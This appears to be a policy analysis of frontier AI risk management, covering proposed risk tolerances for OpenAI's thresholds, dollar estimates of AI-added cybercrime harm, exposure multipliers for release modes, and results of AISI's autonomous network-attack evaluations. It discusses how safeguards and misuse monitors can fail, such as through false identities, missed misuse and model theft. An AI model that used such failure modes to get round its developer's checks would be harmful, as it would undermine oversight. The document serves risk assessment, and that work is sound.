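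Campos and colleagues want companies that set their own tolerance to consult the public too. But in SaferAI's ratings in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, consulting the public or regulators is worth only a tenth of the mark for setting a tolerance, so a company could choose a number in private and still score well.

### What remains unresolved

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists questions that any of these schemes would have to answer. Several of its 29 authors belong to SaferAI or to Raman's centre at Berkeley, so some of the schemes' own supporters acknowledge these difficulties.

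One question is how to tie the criteria for accepting risk to actual harm. Ziosi and colleagues assign this work to AI companies, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public. They do not include regulators, though they do list them for the task of making companies apply their criteria consistently. Researchers therefore agree more on who should have the final say than on who should do the preparatory work.

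Companies also have not agreed on a baseline. They compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model only has to be about as safe as the one before, total risk can rise substantially even though each comparison shows little change. OpenAI largely avoids this problem in biology by using a fixed 2021 baseline for its High threshold, but not in its assessment of safeguards, which considers competitors' models.

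Nobody has settled how to add up different risks either. Deaths from biological attacks can be added to deaths from cyberattacks, but lost privacy and damaged trust have no common unit. Some industries let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether AI companies may do the same, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to rule out a model.

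Another difficulty is that risks add up across companies. If five developers each accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, the total is about 1 in 2,000 a year, even if all five keep to their limits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) warns that companies' differing practices make it hard to understand the overall risk and each developer's share of it. OpenAI cannot decide how much risk its competitors may add, which is a practical argument for a regulator, separate from the argument about legitimacy.

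### What OpenAI would publish and outsiders could check

Each proposal would give outsiders something to check that they can't check now, provided OpenAI published the necessary figures:

| Proposal | What OpenAI would have to publish | What an outsider could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | The tolerance, the main risk models and any exceptions | Whether High and Critical follow from the tolerance | Whether the risk models omit an important route to harm |
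| Campos and colleagues | The tolerance, the paired thresholds and the results for each model | Whether the safeguards met the target for that model's score | Whether the link between scores and harm is right |
| Raman and colleagues | The baseline, the permitted increase and the design of the uplift study | Whether a model exceeded the limit, by repeating the study | How much total risk the limit allows |

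Raman and colleagues' proposal would be the easiest for OpenAI to adopt, since the company would only have to say how much help counts as "meaningful" in its definition of High. Outsiders would learn the most from SaferAI's proposal, which would let them compare each new model's safeguards with a target. But Campos and colleagues do not insist that companies publish everything outsiders would need to make that comparison. They ask developers to share test results with relevant stakeholders "as appropriate", and describe the register that links risk scores to safeguards as an internal tool.

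OpenAI would have good reason to keep some of this material private, because a detailed risk model for biology could show attackers which steps are hardest and where an AI model would help most. The company could give those details to a regulator or an outside assessor, who would check the estimates of *A* and *s*. OpenAI would then publish only the tolerance, the permitted failure rate and the measured failure rate. Those figures would reveal little about how to make a weapon, but anyone could use them to see whether OpenAI had released a model whose safeguards failed more often than its limit allowed.

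## An estimate of the harm behind OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds

Comparing a capability threshold with a risk tolerance requires an estimate of how much harm a model at that threshold would do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues made such an estimate for cybersecurity in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). They wanted a common minimum threshold that outsiders could check at every company. The companies' current wording makes that difficult. OpenAI's High threshold describes what a model can do, Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold.

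Anterola and colleagues therefore estimate how many dollars of harm a year would be added by a model that meets OpenAI's definition of High. They leave out Critical because neither rival has an equivalent threshold.

### The calculation

The expected harm from one type of attack is the number of attempts a year (*N*), times the chance that each succeeds (*P*), times the harm per success (*h*). The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it, added up over all types of attack:

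Added harm = Σ [(*N* × *P* × *h* with AI) − (*N* × *P* × *h* without AI)]

Take ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed, at $4 million each, which makes $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add 10% more attempts if anyone could use it, and that 60% of these would succeed:

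5,000 × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion

They repeat this for ten types of attack, which fall into three groups:

| Type of attack | Harm without AI, per year | Extra attempts with AI | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass crime, such as fraud and ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | 10–20% | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | 10% | $18 billion |
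| The most sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure | $90 billion | 2–5% | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | $67.9 billion |

The table counts only the extra attempts. It leaves existing criminals' success rates unchanged, although a publicly available model would presumably help them too. If their success rates in the first two groups rose to those of the extra attempts, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

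### Where the inputs come from

The $500 billion estimate comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI report by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026). They reviewed 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and built their own from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending. Individuals lose about $200 billion a year, much of it to fraud. Businesses lose another $200 billion, and defence costs a further $100 billion. The 90% confidence interval, which excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

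Anterola and colleagues chose how to divide that $500 billion total among the ten types of attack. They acknowledge that the large share for mass crime is therefore a modelling choice, not a finding. They also chose the numbers of extra attempts, and describe all these parameters as their own priors, meant to illustrate the method.

Their main evidence about capability is a simulated company network built by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. No model completed it before 2026. In the results that Anterola and colleagues use, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 trials and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. (In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 managed 3 of 10.)

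Anterola and colleagues use the 6 in 10 directly as the success rate of extra attacks on large companies. This is a big assumption, because AISI describes its test networks as small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. They also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They don't resolve the discrepancy.

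But using 8.4% instead of 60% only lowers the added harm from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. Anterola and colleagues still estimate $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the test, almost three quarters of their estimate for Mythos Preview, because they leave the figures for mass crime unchanged. The dollar figures therefore cannot show at what capability a threshold should be set.

### How widely a company releases the model

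The estimate so far assumes public access, meaning that anyone can send requests to a model on the company's servers. For other kinds of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor for exposure:

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.6 | $39.3 billion |
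| Trusted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff only | close to 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for trusted customers rises with the attacker's skill. Identity checks would stop most petty criminals, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate business.

Each multiplier is the product of four fractions, plus an allowance for leaks such as theft of the model. The fractions are the share of attackers who get access, the share of the model's ability they can still use, how heavily they can use it, and the chance that monitors miss them. With invented figures, a company might achieve

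20% × 50% × 50% × 20% + 0.5% = 1.5%

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year under public access. To keep the added harm under $1 billion, a figure they borrow from California's law, the exposure multiplier would have to be about 1.5%. This target depends heavily on the assumed cost of cybercrime. The multiplier could be as high as 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, but would have to be about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

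Anterola and colleagues also chose the multipliers themselves, and nobody has audited those choices. Access for trusted customers passes at $0.32 billion, but it would fail if exposure were slightly more than three times what they assume. Auditors would have to find out how often false identities pass the checks, how often monitors miss misuse, and how easily attackers could take over a customer's account or steal the model. No regulator can currently demand such an audit for a threshold shared by several companies.

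Safeguards on OpenAI's servers also don't restrict models that people can download. AISI found that one of these, GLM-5.2, got as far through the simulated network as a Claude model released less than seven months earlier.

### The proposed minimum trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose that a company add safeguards once a model can complete AISI's simulated attack at all, a threshold they do not base on the dollar figures. The company would fix the number of trials in advance and limit each to 100 million tokens, because models do better with more tokens and AISI found no point at which the improvement stopped. Higher thresholds would cover finding software flaws independently and breaking into well-defended targets.

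Their reason is that the first full completions, in April 2026, marked a clear change in what models could do. People can agree more easily on whether a model ever succeeds than on a particular success rate, such as 5%. The trigger would therefore stand even if the harm estimate were badly wrong. This choice is sensible, especially since the dollar figures would set the trigger at a much lower capability.

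They also wanted to avoid a trigger that depends on one lucky run, so they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success always meets that condition. For example, one completion in ten trials gives a lower end of about 0.25%. If they required more than 1%, a model would need two completions in ten.

OpenAI's threshold was stricter than this minimum, since the company first treated a model as High in February 2026, two months before any model completed the test. The trigger would have mattered more at Anthropic, because its policy had no cybersecurity threshold and its Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5.

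By December the test was so easy for the strongest models that it could not distinguish between them. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models, with their safeguards off, solved a much harder network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Still, OpenAI placed Sol at High and Astra at Critical, so a test like this might help define the upper threshold that Anterola and colleagues left out.

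### A yearly total and a single disaster

California's $1 billion figure applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say they use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point. It is a very low threshold for a yearly total, and almost any popular tool that made fraud slightly easier could cause that much harm. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 0.2% rise in cybercrime would reach $1 billion, and say the data are too poor to show such increases directly.

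OpenAI defines severe harm as starting at hundreds of billions of dollars, and the estimated $67.9 billion is below that even as a yearly total. By this estimate, OpenAI would not have to cut exposure at all under that threshold, but would have to cut it by 98.5% under the other limit.

A tolerance for catastrophes needs the probability of a single large event. The table behind the estimate contains only two types of attack that cost $1 billion or more on average, those on critical infrastructure and those on a whole country. Multiplying the extra attempts by their chances of success gives

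1.2 × 0.2% + 0.24 × 0.1% ≈ 0.0026 a year

or about one success in 380 years. This is closer to the form of a risk tolerance, but Anterola and colleagues had little basis for those success rates, which they kept small because they did not expect Mythos Preview to help such attackers much. Even the costliest type of attack averages only $10 billion. The estimate is mainly about ordinary crime and says very little about the disasters that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent.

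The total also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues found that if defensive AI cancelled out all the added mass crime, $18.25 billion of it would remain, still far above $1 billion.

### Why biology and AI research need different methods

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but measure harm in casualties. They could not put numbers into it because sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide the data. In cybersecurity, crime data can later reveal a bad estimate, but these attacks are too rare to allow that check.

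They also found no equivalent of AISI's network test. A suitable test would have to cover a whole attack, leave room for better models to score higher, and have the backing of several companies. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, while the hardest stages require materials and practical skill. Suppose a model raises the chance of getting the knowledge right from 50% to 100%, and the practical stages together succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The overall chance of success doubles, but only from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories may be making the practical stages easier too.

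Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering a whole attack, but the results are hard to interpret. Access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. Anthropic used small samples and gave no confidence intervals. Anterola and colleagues therefore only outline a future trigger, which would require experts to estimate how much a model helps at each practical stage.

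For automated AI research, they do not estimate harm at all, because nobody has seen such a thing happen and there is no single route from it to a disaster. They start from thresholds the companies have already accepted. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, sustained for a year. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". If that means three months, both produce the same amount of extra progress:

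(2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

They propose the fivefold version as the common minimum and measure progress with an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points on its version of the index in the 134 days before Mythos Preview. An earlier gain of the same size had taken 357 days, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of fivefold. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but it shows only what the companies have agreed to, not whether a fivefold acceleration would be safe. It also measures only progress made before the newest model could have sped up research.

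### SaferAI's estimates

Anterola and colleagues took their approach from SaferAI's researchers, but used single figures where SaferAI calls for expert estimates with ranges. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI aims to support statements such as "a 10% probability of more than $1 billion in added damage a year", which someone could compare directly with a risk tolerance.

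SaferAI's study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* shows how much work it takes to estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The researchers modelled nine scenarios, from amateur fraud to espionage by governments. They invited 43 experts, and nine accepted. For one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible figures.

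The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and a system able to complete every task in the two hacking tests would raise them much further. Depending on the scenario, AI mainly added attackers, improved their chances of success or increased the damage.

In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The researchers think this is partly because Claude reasoned that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because it gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, a difference unrelated to real attackers.

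Claude's answers can be compared with those of human experts only in the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' expected increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's, so the other eight results may be far too low. Some of the human judgements were also odd. For example, one expert estimated only a third as many attackers with AI as without it.

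The researchers rightly advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, so their results don't measure how well a company's safeguards work. They also asked experts about average losses, which they concede is a poor way to capture rare disasters.

The two groups' baselines also differ several hundredfold. SaferAI's researchers put losses in their ransomware scenario at about $102 million a year without AI, while Anterola and colleagues attribute $55 billion to ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. SaferAI's scenario covers only one kind of attacker and one method of entry, which explains some of the gap. But if the definition of an attack can change the estimate that much, a company could meet a dollar limit just by defining its scenarios narrowly.

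### Whether such estimates can carry a tolerance

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on numbers like these. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative despite the uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. Ziosi and colleagues warn against settling too early on simplified risk scores, since one risk may involve many interacting scenarios. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that tests of ability are not enough without evidence of whether attackers adopt the tools. The estimate of 10–20% more mass crime lacks such evidence.

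Even so, the estimate is precise enough for some decisions. If the limit were $1 billion a year, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would exceed it even at the bottom of the baseline's range, where the added harm is $13.6 billion. If AI also produced only a tenth of the extra attempts assumed, the added harm would be about $1.4 billion, still slightly over the limit. If the limit were $100 billion, the estimate couldn't be used to determine whether public access stays within it, because the range runs from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

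The estimates are good enough to rank kinds of release and to show which safeguards need auditing. They could also support a tolerance for the yearly cost of cybercrime if OpenAI required the top of the estimated range to be well below its limit, but they can't support a tolerance for severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

Estimating this harm would take models of rare, very large events, and few such models exist. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* attempts one for self-spreading attacks like WannaCry and NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage in 2017. It combines past cases with a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters.

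OpenAI could improve all of these estimates because it knows how many accounts it has banned for attempted cyberattacks, how often its monitors miss planted test cases, and how many applicants for trusted access fail its checks. Outside researchers have had to guess at these figures, and the conclusion about trusted access depends on them.
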